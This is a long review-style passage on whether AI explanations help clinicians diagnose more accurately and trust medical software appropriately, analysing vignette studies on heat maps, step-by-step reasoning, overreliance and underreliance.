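Some researchers reply that a clinician doesn't need to know what caused the output. If the explanation gives good medical reasons for the diagnosis, she can check them against the patient, just as she would check a colleague's reasons without asking how he thought of the diagnosis.

This reply works for the woman with anemia. If the software returns "iron deficiency, because ferritin is 8", the clinician can look up the result and knows that low ferritin has hardly any other cause. These facts justify the diagnosis even if the model actually reached it by matching the patient to a similar case in its training data. The reply holds whenever the clinician can look up the stated findings, knows what they mean, and needs nothing else to reach the diagnosis.

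Checking the facts listed in an explanation fails when the explanation omits a finding that matters. For the patient with rheumatoid arthritis, the software might return "iron deficiency is unlikely, because ferritin is 50 and the cut-off is 45". Both numbers are correct and easy to check, but the explanation leaves out the inflammation. The clinician will notice only if she thinks of it herself, so she has to compare the explanation with the whole record, not just confirm what it lists.

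A good justification doesn't show how the software will behave with the next patient. If a classifier recognizes iron deficiency by the prescription for iron tablets, a language model can still write a sound explanation based on ferritin for every patient the classifier gets right. A clinician who checks 50 of these explanations may conclude that the software uses ferritin correctly, but the classifier will miss patients who have low ferritin and no prescription.

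The reply also fails when the reader can't judge the claim. Afolabi and colleagues had five physicians and ten laypeople rate the three models' answers to 30 medical questions from an online forum. The physicians found clear differences in accuracy, completeness and potential for harm, while the laypeople rated the models about equally. A clinician reading outside her specialty knows far more than a layperson, but she may have the same difficulty judging a claim about a rare disease.

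Doctors also sometimes give reasons that occurred to them afterwards. Barez and colleagues argue that faithfulness is still a fair standard for software, because people can question a human expert and check the account against documents, while users often accept a chain of thought without checking it. Researchers can also, at least in principle, inspect a model's internal calculations, which they can't reasonably do with a doctor's thinking. Current methods are resource-intensive and don't work well on the largest models.

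### A test before release

A vendor could test the faithfulness of its system's explanations on several hundred cases like those the product will handle. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) recommends a separate experiment of this kind, because nobody can score faithfulness from the output alone. It also recommends that such tests move from multiple-choice answers to written lists of possible diagnoses.

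The vendor would make several versions of each case. In one, a single finding changes in a way that should alter the diagnosis. *MedEinst* (2026) does this with pairs of cases that are identical except for one item, such as a previous collapsed lung in one and a previous deep vein clot in the other. Another version would add a realistic but mistaken suggestion, like a referring doctor's guess or a patient's belief. A third would only reword the case, to about the same extent as the other changes. The vendor should run every version several times, since a model can give different answers to the same question.

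The vendor could then report how much more often the answer changed after a real change to the input than after rewording, and how often the explanation mentioned the input change when the answer changed. If a planted suggestion changes 115 of 500 diagnoses and 60% of the explanations for those 115 omit it, the 95% interval for that share is about 51% to 69%, which is precise enough to be useful. The vendor should also give the figures separately for wrong diagnoses. If one model explains another's labels, the vendor should supply some wrong labels and count how many the explaining model justifies.

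Reviewers could also read a sample of the explanations and look for errors that the model corrects without comment, as *Lightweight Language Models are Prone to Reasoning Errors* did. None of this requires access to the model's internals, so a vendor that builds on another company's model could do it too.

If the displayed reasoning rarely mentioned planted hints that had influenced the answer, that would be enough to show that clinicians can't rely on it to explain how the system works. Frequent mentions would be weaker evidence that they can, because a model can mention a planted hint while its other steps have no effect on the answer, as Barez and colleagues note. In either case, the vendor could present the text as reasons for the clinician to check, not as a record of how the software reached the diagnosis.

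## Do explanations make clinicians more accurate?

An explanation may make clinicians more accurate even if it does not describe how the software reached its answer. Researchers usually test this in vignette studies, experiments in which clinicians judge written or pictured cases instead of their own patients.

### Explained labels and bare labels

A hospital that already has a classifier needs to know how much more accurate its clinicians would be with explanations than with the label alone. Many studies instead compare clinicians who see an explained label with clinicians who see no AI, so any improvement combines the effects of the label and the explanation.

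*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment that separated the effect of a model's prediction from the effect of its explanation. Thirty-five neurosurgeons read 25 brain MRIs without AI, then with a model's prediction, then with the prediction and a heat map. They were right 82.5% of the time without AI, 87.7% with the prediction and 88.5% with both. The prediction accounts for 5.2 points of the six-point gain, and the 0.8-point gain from adding the heat map was not statistically significant. Without the prediction-only condition, the whole gain would have seemed to come from the heat map.

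Ud Din and colleagues reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations of medical images. Of the 34 that explicitly measured the effect on clinical decisions, 23 found an improvement, six had mixed results, four found no effect and one found harm. The 23 improvements are weak evidence that explanations add anything to a label, because the review accepted either no AI or no explanation as the baseline. They include the neurosurgeons' rise from 82.5% to 88.5%. The studies were also small, with a median of 10 clinicians, and the reviewers rated 31 of them at high risk of bias.

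### Overreliance and underreliance

An average can also hide opposite effects. Overreliance is following AI advice that is wrong, and underreliance is rejecting AI advice that is right. Suppose a program looks for bleeding in 100 brain scans and is right about 80 of them:

| | Clinician follows the advice | Clinician rejects the advice |
|---|---|---|
| Advice is right (80 scans) | 68 | 12 (underreliance) |
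| Advice is wrong (20 scans) | 8 (overreliance) | 12 |

The question has only two answers, so a clinician who rejects wrong advice gets the scan right. She gets 80 scans right, 68 by following right advice and 12 by rejecting wrong advice, which is no better than the program alone. She makes 12 errors by rejecting right advice (underreliance) and 8 by following wrong advice (overreliance). Underreliance causes more errors, even though she rejects only 15% of the right advice and follows 40% of the wrong advice, because most of the advice is right.

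Let a be the share of advice that is right, u the share of right advice she rejects, and o the share of wrong advice she follows. Then

accuracy = a × (1 − u) + (1 − a) × (1 − o)

Ideally, an explanation would help a clinician tell right advice from wrong, lowering both u, her error rate when the advice is right, and o, her error rate when it is wrong. An explanation that only makes the advice more persuasive lowers u but raises o. Suppose it cuts u from 15% to 5% and raises o from 40% to 60%. If the program is right 80% of the time, her accuracy rises from 80% to 84%. If the program is right only half the time, her accuracy falls from 72.5% to 67.5%.

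The formula is too generous for open-ended diagnosis, where a clinician can reject a wrong label and still not find the right one.

### Radiologists and step-by-step reasoning

The study closest to a comparison between a pathway and a label comes from Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*. They recruited 101 radiologists in the US, who had on average almost 14 years of medical experience. Each radiologist wrote diagnoses for the same 20 cases, which consisted of a short description and one or two CT or MRI images. Spitzer and colleagues randomly assigned them to work without AI or with one of three kinds of advice from GPT-4, an older language model:

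| Advice | Radiologists | How often the advice was right | Gain over no AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24 | | |
| One diagnosis, with little or no explanation | 24 | 75% | 5.0 points (P = 0.150) |
| Ranked list of five diagnoses, with reasons | 30 | 65% for the first, 80% for any of the five | 2.5 points (P = 0.446) |
| One diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning | 23 | 80% | 12.2 points (P = 0.001) |

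Radiologists who saw the step-by-step reasoning were 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw only the diagnosis (P = 0.040). The P value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the form of the advice had no effect on accuracy. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helps physicians "identify and correct potential errors".

Part of the gain probably came from better advice, because asking GPT-4 to reason step by step also raised the number of cases it got right from 15 to 16 out of 20. If radiologists follow correct advice 90% of the time and get 30% of cases right when the advice is wrong, one more case with correct advice would raise their accuracy by (90 − 30)/20 = 3 points, a good part of the 7.2-point gain.

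Spitzer and colleagues tried to remove this effect in two ways. When they adjusted statistically for whether the diagnosis and explanation were right, step-by-step reasoning was still better than the bare diagnosis (P = 0.016). When they kept only the cases in which GPT-4 was right in all three formats or wrong in all three, accuracy was 89.6% with the bare diagnosis, 94.0% with step-by-step reasoning and 95.8% with the ranked list, and the advantage of step-by-step reasoning was no longer significant. As they point out, this comparison leaves out the cases where the format mattered most, but it is also the one in which the advice given to radiologists differed least in quality.

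The 7.2-point difference is also uncertain because the groups were small, and its 95% interval runs from 0.3 to 14.2 points. If radiologists vary as much as they did here, a study would need about 180 of them across the two groups, instead of 47, to have an 80% chance of detecting a real five-point difference.

Adjusting for the radiologists' experience, computer skills and other background made the result weaker still. The paper reports a gain of 7.0 points over the diagnosis alone (P = 0.081), but it gives the same numbers for the comparison with the no-AI group, so one of the two is probably a mistake.

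### Did the radiologists check the steps?

Spitzer and colleagues also recorded how often the radiologists' diagnoses matched GPT-4's. The ranges below cover advice with correct and incorrect explanations:

| Advice | Followed when the diagnosis was right | Followed when the diagnosis was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| One diagnosis | 81–90% | 25–31% |
| Ranked list (first diagnosis) | 75–88% | 63–80% |
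| Step-by-step reasoning | 91–94% | 30% |

Radiologists who saw the reasoning rejected wrong diagnoses much more often than those who saw the list, but no more often than those who saw only the diagnosis. Compared with the diagnosis alone, the reasoning did make them more willing to accept correct diagnoses.

The radiologists also followed a correct diagnosis about as often when the explanation was wrong (94.0%) as when it was right (90.8%). If they had relied on the explanation's steps to judge the diagnosis, a wrong explanation should have made them more doubtful. They may instead have checked the diagnosis against the images and ignored the faulty step.

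One of the cases shows how a reader can miss such a step. A 59-year-old woman, blind in her right eye for years, had a mass behind it and signs of cancer elsewhere in her body. The step-by-step answer correctly diagnosed a melanoma of the eye that had spread. One of its steps was headed "Pathological Confirmation", but the case description mentioned only that surgeons had removed the eye, partly to obtain tissue, and gave no result from that tissue.

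The ranked list for the same patient put "metastatic carcinoma" first and omitted melanoma. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five can look complete and discourage doctors from considering other diagnoses. This plausibly explains why the list helped so little, even though it contained the right diagnosis as often as the step-by-step answer did. Doctors already work with differential diagnoses, so they might have been expected to find this format the most useful.

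In this study, GPT-4's "bare" diagnoses averaged 63 words and often included a brief rationale. A classifier's label has no rationale, so these results may understate the difference between a full explanation and a label alone.

### Family doctors and skin conditions

A larger test of four kinds of AI advice points the other way. In *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) asked 153 primary care physicians to diagnose skin conditions from 12 photographs each. *Nature Medicine* published the study in August 2026, according to Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*. The labels came from an image classifier that was right in about 79% of the cases. Some physicians saw only the label and the classifier's confidence. Others also saw a heat map, similar images, or a text explanation written by a separate language model.

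Without AI, the physicians' first diagnosis was right only 11.5% of the time. The bare label raised their accuracy by 25.8 points and the text explanation by 17.7, the smallest gain of the four. The 8.1-point difference could easily be due to chance (P = 0.268), with an interval from 20.7 points worse to 4.4 points better for the explanation. Zewe's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, an MIT summary of the study, reports that clinicians "performed best when given only a model's prediction". This is true of the averages, but it doesn't establish that text explanations reduce accuracy. An earlier melanoma study by Chanda and colleagues also found no significant gain in accuracy from adding explanations.

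Xu and colleagues report that wrong advice hardly changed the physicians' accuracy, whichever explanation came with it. They attribute this to expertise, and Xu told Zewe that a clinician "already has a diagnosis in mind" and checks the AI against it. But the physicians' accuracy was 11.5%, so the diagnosis they had in mind was usually wrong. Wrong advice can only lower accuracy in cases the doctor would otherwise have got right, and there were few of those. The study is therefore poor evidence that family doctors resist bad advice.

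The same problem affects the study's measure of deference. Xu and colleagues call participants deferential if every answer they got right was one on which the AI was also right. Each physician saw two or three cases with wrong advice. A doctor who is right 11.5% of the time and ignores the AI completely would get all of these wrong with a probability of about

0.885^2.5 = 74%

Most physicians could therefore be classed as deferential even if they had not deferred to anything. This may partly explain why the physicians classed as deferential were also the least accurate without AI.

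Text explanations had one benefit for the physicians, whose confidence matched their accuracy better (a correlation of 0.49, compared with 0.08 without AI). A doctor who knows which of her diagnoses are doubtful can refer those patients to a dermatologist, although the physicians in this study could not make referrals.

### People without medical training

In the other half of the study, 623 people with no medical background judged whether photographs showed a melanoma or a harmless mole. They were right 69.7% of the time unaided, so wrong advice could turn many correct answers into wrong ones. Each person saw ten images with correct advice and two with wrong advice.

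| Advice | Change when the AI was right | Change when the AI was wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label only | +8.6 points | −14.6 points | +4.8 points |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Text explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

Every kind of explanation made people follow the advice more, whether it was right or wrong, and text had the largest effect. It had the highest overall gain only because the AI was right in 10 of the 12 cases. If a is the share of advice that is right, and the effects stay the same size, text does better than the label alone when

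13.4a − 21.1(1 − a) > 8.6a − 14.6(1 − a)

which means when a is above about 58%. With a less accurate classifier, the same explanations would do more harm than good.

This is close to the purely persuasive explanation in the brain-scan example. Whether doctors respond the same way probably depends on how well they know the condition. Xu and colleagues also gave the physicians' task to 320 medical students, who relied on the AI more than the physicians did, both when it was right and when it was wrong.

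### Studies with only correct advice

Some of the most encouraging results come from studies in which the advice was never wrong. In *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2023) gave 222 physicians chest X-rays with correct findings and diagnoses. Half of the physicians' cases had markings on the X-ray showing where the problem was. With the markings, emergency and internal medicine doctors were 5.7 points more accurate (P = 0.042), and radiologists 3.4 points more accurate (P = 0.120).

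This study has the right control, since everyone received the same advice and only the markings differed. It shows that pointing to the right place on an image helps doctors who are not image specialists. It can't show whether markings would also lead them to accept a wrong diagnosis, because none of the advice was wrong. The markings were also correct, whereas a model's heat map can highlight the wrong part of an image. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* also reports a benefit and has the same limitation. Its researchers acknowledge that agreeing with wrong advice would have different consequences.

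### When the model is biased

In *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2023), Jabbour and colleagues gave clinicians written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure, including examination findings, laboratory results and chest X-rays. For each patient, the clinicians estimated whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. According to The Hospitalist, each clinician saw two cases without AI, six with AI predictions and one with advice from a hypothetical colleague.

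Clinicians were right 73% of the time on the cases without AI. Jabbour and colleagues then showed them predictions from an ordinary model and from one they had deliberately biased, with or without heat maps:

| Model | Label only, compared with no AI | Label and heat map, compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

The heat maps added 1.5 points to the ordinary model's benefit. With the biased model, they recovered about two of the 11 points lost, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. Regulators had hoped that explanations would alert clinicians to a faulty model, but in this study they mostly did not.

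The contrast with the skin study also supports the point about starting accuracy. Bad advice lowered accuracy by 11 percentage points among hospital clinicians who started at 73%, but barely lowered it among family doctors who started at 11.5%.

### Brain scans and right advice that doctors reject

Most of these experiments focus on clinicians who trust AI too much, but *Underreliance Harms Human-AI Collaboration More Than Overreliance in Medical Imaging* (Gaube, Jussupow and colleagues, 2024) found that too little trust did more damage. In this trial, 125 participants looked for bleeding inside the skull on 50 head CT scans. Everyone read each scan three times, in separate sessions: without AI, with an AI prediction, and with the prediction and markings on the scan.

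Participants lost more accuracy by rejecting correct advice than by accepting incorrect advice, and they tended to reject correct advice when they were uncertain. Marked scans reduced underreliance and improved performance, especially on difficult scans with a bleed, but did not make reading faster.

*The Lancet Digital Health* has since published a trial with this design. Yesil (2026), in *Explainable AI Improves Diagnostic Accuracy in Brain Scans*, reports that it included 50 radiologists and 75 less experienced participants, and that the advice was right for 80% of the scans. Correct advice with markings multiplied the odds of a correct reading by 1.84 (interval 1.49 to 2.28). With such advice, a reader who is right 80% of the time without AI would be right 88% of the time.

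That number compares marked advice with no AI, so it includes the benefit of the prediction as well as the explanation. It also covers only correct advice. The trial's better evidence for explanations is that they reduced underreliance.

The finding about underreliance also depends partly on the design, because when 80% of the advice is right, there are four times as many chances to reject right advice as to accept wrong advice. Real software for common tasks may well be right more often than that, which would make underreliance matter even more. *Calibrating Reliance* tested more than 300 medical professionals on tasks from knee scans to heart recordings, and also found underreliance more common and more harmful than overreliance. AI advice raised their average accuracy by only two points.

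### Who should go first

Some researchers think the order of work matters more than the explanation, because a doctor who sees the software's diagnosis before forming her own may anchor on it. In the skin study, some physicians committed to a diagnosis before seeing the AI's, and others saw the AI's from the start. The two groups' final accuracy was about the same (a difference of 2 points, P = 0.572). But seeing the AI's diagnosis first raised the share of deferential physicians by 19 points among those with text explanations, the largest rise of the four formats. Xu and colleagues recommend that clinicians diagnose first, although the measure of deference has the weakness described above.

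Everett, Bunning and colleagues found some evidence for the opposite order in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (2026). They built a version of GPT-4 that analyzed a written case separately from the doctor, then listed where the two agreed and disagreed and criticized each proposed diagnosis. Seventy clinicians, mostly in internal medicine, worked through up to six cases in an hour. Graders who did not know which group each answer came from scored the reasoning, the final diagnosis and the suggested next steps.

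| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| Clinician with conventional resources | 75% |
| Clinician first, then AI | 82% |
| AI first, then clinician | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% |

The overall difference between the two orders was not significant (P = 0.22), but clinicians who saw the AI first scored 8.9 points higher on final diagnosis and next steps (P = 0.026). This is not surprising when the AI alone does better than the clinicians, because a doctor who anchors on its answer is usually anchoring on a good one. The same order could be harmful with a weaker system, which Everett and colleagues did not test.

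GPT-4 seems to have anchored on the doctor's diagnoses when the doctor went first, which was an unexpected drawback. In a sample of cases, its supposedly independent list included all three of the clinician's initial diagnoses 48% of the time when it had been given them beforehand, and only 3% of the time when it had not. A hospital that wants an independent second opinion would therefore have to withhold the doctor's diagnosis from the software until the software has produced its own.

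After seeing the AI's analysis, clinicians who had diagnosed first improved their answers on final diagnosis and next steps in 52 cases and made them worse in 12. An earlier trial with the same written cases found no significant benefit from an ordinary version of the language model. Everett and colleagues plausibly credit their design for the difference. But no group saw only the AI's diagnoses, so it is unclear whether the criticism and discussion helped or whether the diagnoses alone would have been enough.

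### Why the results differ

Only some of these studies allow a comparison between an explained label and a label alone:

| Study | Explanation | Change from label alone | Was some advice wrong? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurosurgeons, brain MRI | Heat map | +0.8 points | Yes |
| Spitzer and colleagues, radiologists | Step-by-step reasoning | +7.2 | Yes |
| Spitzer and colleagues, radiologists | Ranked list | −2.5 | Yes |
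| Xu and colleagues, family doctors | Text | −8.1 | Yes |
| Gaube and colleagues, non-radiologists | Markings on the X-ray | +5.7 | No |
| Gaube and colleagues, radiologists | Markings on the X-ray | +3.4 | No |
| Jabbour and colleagues, ordinary model | Heat map | +1.5 | Yes |
| Jabbour and colleagues, biased model | Heat map | +2.3 | Yes |

Chance explains some of the spread. The two largest differences, 7.2 and −8.1 points, have intervals at least 13 points wide. If the true effect of an explanation is two or three points, small studies will regularly report large gains and large losses.

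The content of an explanation probably matters too. A correct marking on an X-ray is useful to an emergency doctor because she can look again at that spot and see the problem. A heat map over a region that any neurosurgeon would examine anyway adds little. By the same reasoning, an explanation would add little for the woman with anemia, but one that mentioned inflammation could change the diagnosis of the patient with rheumatoid arthritis.

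Longer explanations are not always better. Ud Din and colleagues describe a study in which 28 clinicians diagnosed breast cancer with increasingly detailed explanations. More detail made the advice harder to understand and the clinicians less accurate, and the simplest version worked best. Spitzer and colleagues' ranked lists were longer than their step-by-step answers (209 words against 189) and helped less.

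In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues found that the effect of explanations varied among clinicians estimating the age of a fetus from ultrasound images. An average gain of zero could therefore mean that explanations affect no one, or that they help some clinicians and mislead others. In the second case, a hospital could offer explanations only to the clinicians who benefit.

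Finally, participants in vignette studies have to pay attention to the advice, while busy clinicians may ignore it. Ud Din and colleagues found only one study that tested explained predictions in live clinical work. In that study, 45 emergency physicians received AI predictions with heat maps while treating patients. The model was accurate, but the physicians did not change their diagnoses.

### Pathways have not had this test

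None of these studies compared a pathway with a label, and no published trial seems to have done so. The step-by-step reasoning in Spitzer and colleagues' study comes closest to a pathway. However, GPT-4 had the description and images from the start and wrote out reasons for a diagnosis based on all of them, instead of choosing each test after seeing the result of the last. The radiologists likewise had all the findings before they saw the advice.

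Their result is therefore weak evidence about pathways like those Muyama and colleagues learn from hospital records. A pathway should help most while the clinician is still choosing tests. Before any trial with patients, a vignette study could check this by giving clinicians only the first findings and letting them order tests one at a time. One group would see a label updated after each result, and another would also see the pathway so far and the recommended next test.

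Such a study would need enough wrong diagnoses to measure overreliance, and participants who get a fair share of cases right on their own. It could also check whether clinicians use the content of the steps or are just reassured by seeing them. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* describes an experiment in which researchers shuffled the reasons attached to the AI's recommended insulin dose, so that they no longer made sense, without telling the doctors. If clinicians in the new study followed a pathway with shuffled steps as readily as the real one, they would not be using the content of the steps.

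## Do explanations lead clinicians to trust AI when they should?

An explanation that only reassures a clinician may increase her trust in the software without improving her diagnoses. Developers often hope that explanations will raise trust, but more trust is good only if the software is reliable.

### Trust, reliance and warranted trust

Nicolson and colleagues define trust as an attitude, the expectation that the software will help when the outcome is uncertain and a mistake would matter. Reliance is a behavior, the extent to which the software changes the clinician's decision. A clinician may doubt the software but follow it because she is in a hurry, or trust it but overrule it because she is sure of her own answer.

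Trust is warranted if the software is reliable for the kind of patient being treated. *Investigating How Clinicians Form Trust in an AI-Based Mental Health Model* (Kelly, Bhardwaj and colleagues, 2025) describes two grounds for trust. Intrinsic trust comes from seeing that the model's reasoning matches what the user expects, and explanations appeal to this kind. Extrinsic trust comes from evidence of how well the model performs, such as validation studies. The psychologists interviewed at a Danish online clinic liked seeing which answers counted for and against a prediction, but they also asked for continuing evaluation data. They would trust the model only for low-risk work such as screening before an interview.

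Researchers usually measure trust with a questionnaire, for example by asking clinicians how strongly they agree with "I trust the algorithm" on a scale from 1 to 5. To measure reliance, they compare a clinician's decisions before and after she sees the advice. If the decision is a number, they can calculate the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (first estimate − final estimate) / (first estimate − model's estimate)

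Suppose a sonographer estimates from an ultrasound image that a fetus is 30 weeks old, the model estimates 26 weeks, and she settles on 27. She has moved three of the four weeks toward the model's estimate, so the weight is 0.75. A weight of 0 means she ignored the model, and a weight of 1 means she adopted its estimate.

Researchers need the true age to judge whether she was right to move, because the weight does not show this. Nicolson and colleagues call reliance appropriate if the clinician moves toward the model's estimate when it was closer to the truth than her own, and does not move toward it otherwise. If the fetus is 27 weeks old, the sonographer was right to move, but if it is 29 weeks old, her first estimate was better than the model's and she relied on the model too much.

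*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) points out that for a diagnosis with only two possible answers, the share of appropriate decisions equals the clinician's accuracy. Researchers learn more than accuracy only if they report separately how people responded to correct and incorrect advice.

### More trust, same accuracy

*Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (Chanda, Hauser and colleagues, 2024) measured trust, reliance and accuracy in the same clinicians. In the study, 116 clinicians from many countries judged whether magnified images of the skin showed a melanoma or a harmless mole, first without AI, then with its diagnosis, and finally with the diagnosis and an explanation. The explanation listed features that dermatologists look for, such as grey patterns or black dots near the edge, and outlined them on the image. The software called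 a lesion a melanoma if it detected at least two melanoma features, so the listed features helped determine the label.

| | No AI | Diagnosis only | Diagnosis and explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 66.2% | 72.3% | 73.2% |
| Agreement with the AI | | 77.1% | 79.5% |
| Agreement when the AI was wrong | | 63.0% | 67.9% |
| Average confidence score | | 7.5 | 7.8 |
| Average trust score | | 6.7 | 7.0 |

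Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of melanomas and the share of moles that a clinician identifies correctly. The AI's diagnosis alone clearly improved it. Adding the explanation raised it by another 0.9 points, which could easily be chance (P = 0.34). With the explanation, 52 clinicians did better, 34 did worse and 30 did the same.

Trust and confidence still rose by statistically significant amounts. Chanda and colleagues report increases of 17.5% for trust and 12.3% for confidence, but the average scores rose by only about 3.5% each. The larger figures are probably averages of the percentage change for each image, which exaggerate rises from low scores. For example, if one score goes from 2 to 4 and another from 4 to 2, the changes are +100% and −50%, which average +25% even though the average score has not changed.

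Even the smaller rise may not be entirely due to the explanations. Everyone saw the explained diagnoses last, after judging the same images with the diagnosis alone, and may have grown more confident with practice. Ruling this out would require a second group that saw the diagnosis alone both times.

A hospital that asked its doctors whether the explanations helped would probably hear that they did, and it might then pay for explanations that left diagnoses unchanged. Higher trust is not necessarily a mistake here, because the classifier's balanced accuracy was 81% on its test images and the clinicians might have done better by following it more often. They would have gained most by following it more when it was right, but the explanations do not seem to have had that effect. Agreement with wrong diagnoses rose by 4.8 points, compared with 2.4 points for agreement overall, though the 4.8-point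 rise could be due to chance (interval −1.2 to 10.9).

Trust scores averaged 7.55 when the clinician agreed with the AI and 4.8 when she disagreed, which suggests that clinicians trusted the AI largely when it confirmed their own opinion. In the last phase, the AI also displayed how certain it was of each diagnosis. Trust averaged 6.95 for the certain diagnoses and 6.96 for the uncertain ones. If clinicians had been adjusting their trust to the AI's reliability, they should have trusted the uncertain diagnoses less.

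### When ratings and decisions move separately

In chest X-ray studies, explanations have changed doctors' decisions without changing the attitudes they report. Prinster, Mahmood and colleagues (2024), in *Care to Explain?*, showed 220 physicians simulated AI advice with one of two kinds of explanation. A local explanation marked the relevant area on the patient's own X-ray. A global explanation compared the X-ray with a typical example of the disease. When the advice was right, physicians were more accurate with local explanations and spent less time considering the advice. The researchers measured trust by how quickly physicians followed or departed from the advice. By this measure, physicians trusted local explanations more, whether the advice was right or wrong. Yet the kind of explanation made no detectable difference to how useful they rated the advice or how confident they felt.

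Gaube and colleagues found something similar. The markings that made non-radiologists more accurate had no meaningful effect on their confidence in the final diagnosis.

In Nicolson and colleagues' study of fetal age, explanations did not significantly change trust or reliance. Nine sonographers and one obstetric registrar estimated fetal age from each of 65 images, first alone, then with the model's estimate, and then with an explanation that compared parts of the image with earlier scans. Their average error fell from 23.5 days to 15.7 with the estimate and to 14.3 with the explanation, but the second drop was not significant. With the explanation, the average weight of advice, which measures reliance, rose from 0.65 to 0.71 (P = 0.58), and agreement with "I trust the algorithm" fell from 3.3 to 3.0 (P = 0.45). With only ten participants, the study could have missed a moderate effect on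 trust or reliance.

The model's own estimates were off by 9.4 days on average, so the clinicians would have been more accurate if they had relied on it more. Even with explanations, they ignored a better estimate from the model about twice as often as they followed a worse one. One participant wrote that if the algorithm "has been proven to be accurate", no further explanation was needed. Another found the heat maps confusing because the highlighted parts of the skull often did not match the part shown in the image. The participant whose error increased the most, of the ten participants, wrote that it was interesting to see how the AI had reached its answer.

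Other studies find that explanations increase reliance. Panigutti, Beretta and colleagues (2022) gave healthcare workers diagnosis forecasts from a decision support system, and the advice influenced their estimates more when it came with an explanation. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* and the studies above use different tasks and explanations, so a single answer is unlikely. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) notes that in clinical studies almost every kind of explanation has changed how much weight clinicians give advice, without necessarily helping them tell right advice from wrong.

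In *The Impact of AI Explanations on Clinicians' Trust and Diagnostic Accuracy*, Rezaeian, Asan and Bayrak (2024) tested whether more explanation produces more trust. Twenty-eight clinicians involved in breast cancer diagnosis judged whether breast images showed healthy tissue, a benign tumor or a malignant tumor. They judged ten images without AI and then ten at each of four levels of advice: a label, a label with probabilities, a label with probabilities and the tumor's location, and a location map that separated high-confidence from low-confidence areas. After each suggestion, they rated how much they agreed with it and how much they trusted it. More explanation did not always improve trust or diagnosis.

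That is useful evidence against simply adding detail, but the study's design limits it. All the clinicians saw the levels of explanation in the same order, so practice or fatigue could have hidden a benefit or created an apparent one. The model was right 81% of the time. If it did about as well on the images in the experiment, each clinician saw only about two wrong suggestions at each level, too few to tell whether any kind of explanation helped them notice a mistake.

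### When clinicians accept more advice

Some researchers measure clinicians' reliance on AI by how often they accept its recommendations. In *Comparison of SHAP and clinician friendly explanations* (2025), 63 surgeons and physicians who had prescribed blood products before operations made decisions about written cases, before and after seeing the software's advice. The advice came as a result alone, as a result with SHAP scores for each input, or with a clinical explanation. Clinicians accepted the advice most often when it came with the clinical explanation. Those who gave higher ratings for trust, satisfaction and usability also accepted more of it.

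The study is good evidence that clinicians respond better to medical reasons than to a chart of scores. But higher acceptance is an improvement only when the advice is right. Acceptance would rise just as much if a clinical explanation made a doctor more willing to order an unnecessary transfusion as it would if the explanation helped her order a necessary one.

*How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians’ Trust in AI* (Rosenbacke, Melhus and colleagues, 2024) reviewed ten studies of practicing clinicians. Five found that explanations raised trust, three found no effect, and in two the result depended on the explanation. Complex or contradictory explanations could lower trust.

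The ten studies are a weak basis for any general claim. One had two physicians, another did not clearly report how many clinicians took part, and the reviewers judged the risk of bias to be at least moderate in all of them. The studies also measured different things. One treated radiologists' confidence in their own readings as a sign of trust. Another asked pathologists whether explanations had increased their trust, a question that invites a favorable answer, and 70% agreed.

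The most informative work in the review is by Naiseh and colleagues, who studied doctors and pharmacists making decisions about cancer drugs. Participants were more inclined to accept recommendations that came with explanations, but the explanations did not help them identify incorrect ones. Interviews revealed two common reasons. Some clinicians skipped the explanations because they were long, repeated what the clinicians already knew or slowed down the decision. Others misunderstood them, or looked in them only for support for what they already thought. Naiseh and colleagues suggest training, and software that sometimes challenges clinicians' assumptions or prompts them to confirm a decision before it takes effect. These measures might reduce overreliance, but they take time, and several participants already said they would be reluctant to use the tool because it demanded so much effort.

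### What else changes trust

Evidence of accuracy seems the most direct reason to trust software, and some healthcare professionals agree. In *Towards HCXAI*, Cadena-Yanez, Bernardini and Gómez (2026) interviewed six healthcare professionals and collected questionnaires from 41. Respondents ranked clinical validation and algorithmic bias above explainability as factors in trusting AI, though they still wanted explanations. They also trusted AI more for administrative work than for clinical decisions. Cadena-Yanez and colleagues conclude that explanations are not a main source of trust. But the study records what a small group said about trust, and people can sincerely believe that validation matters most and still react more to an explanation on the screen than to an accuracy figure.

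Trust in AI may also depend on how useful people find it. In the *ROECSG report*, a survey of 80 people working in radiation oncology, trust in AI was correlated with how much time respondents thought it saved (0.57) and how well they felt they understood its development (0.51). The report concludes that trust comes from useful experience "rather than technical comprehension", but the two correlations are not significantly different, so they do not support that contrast. The survey also cannot show whether saving time creates trust or people who trust the software notice the time it saves.

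Preliminary results from *Why Clinicians Still Trust Humans Over (Gen)AI Systems* (2026) suggest that clinicians find diagnostic advice more credible when it comes from a human expert than from an AI. That preference is unwarranted if the AI is at least as accurate as the expert.

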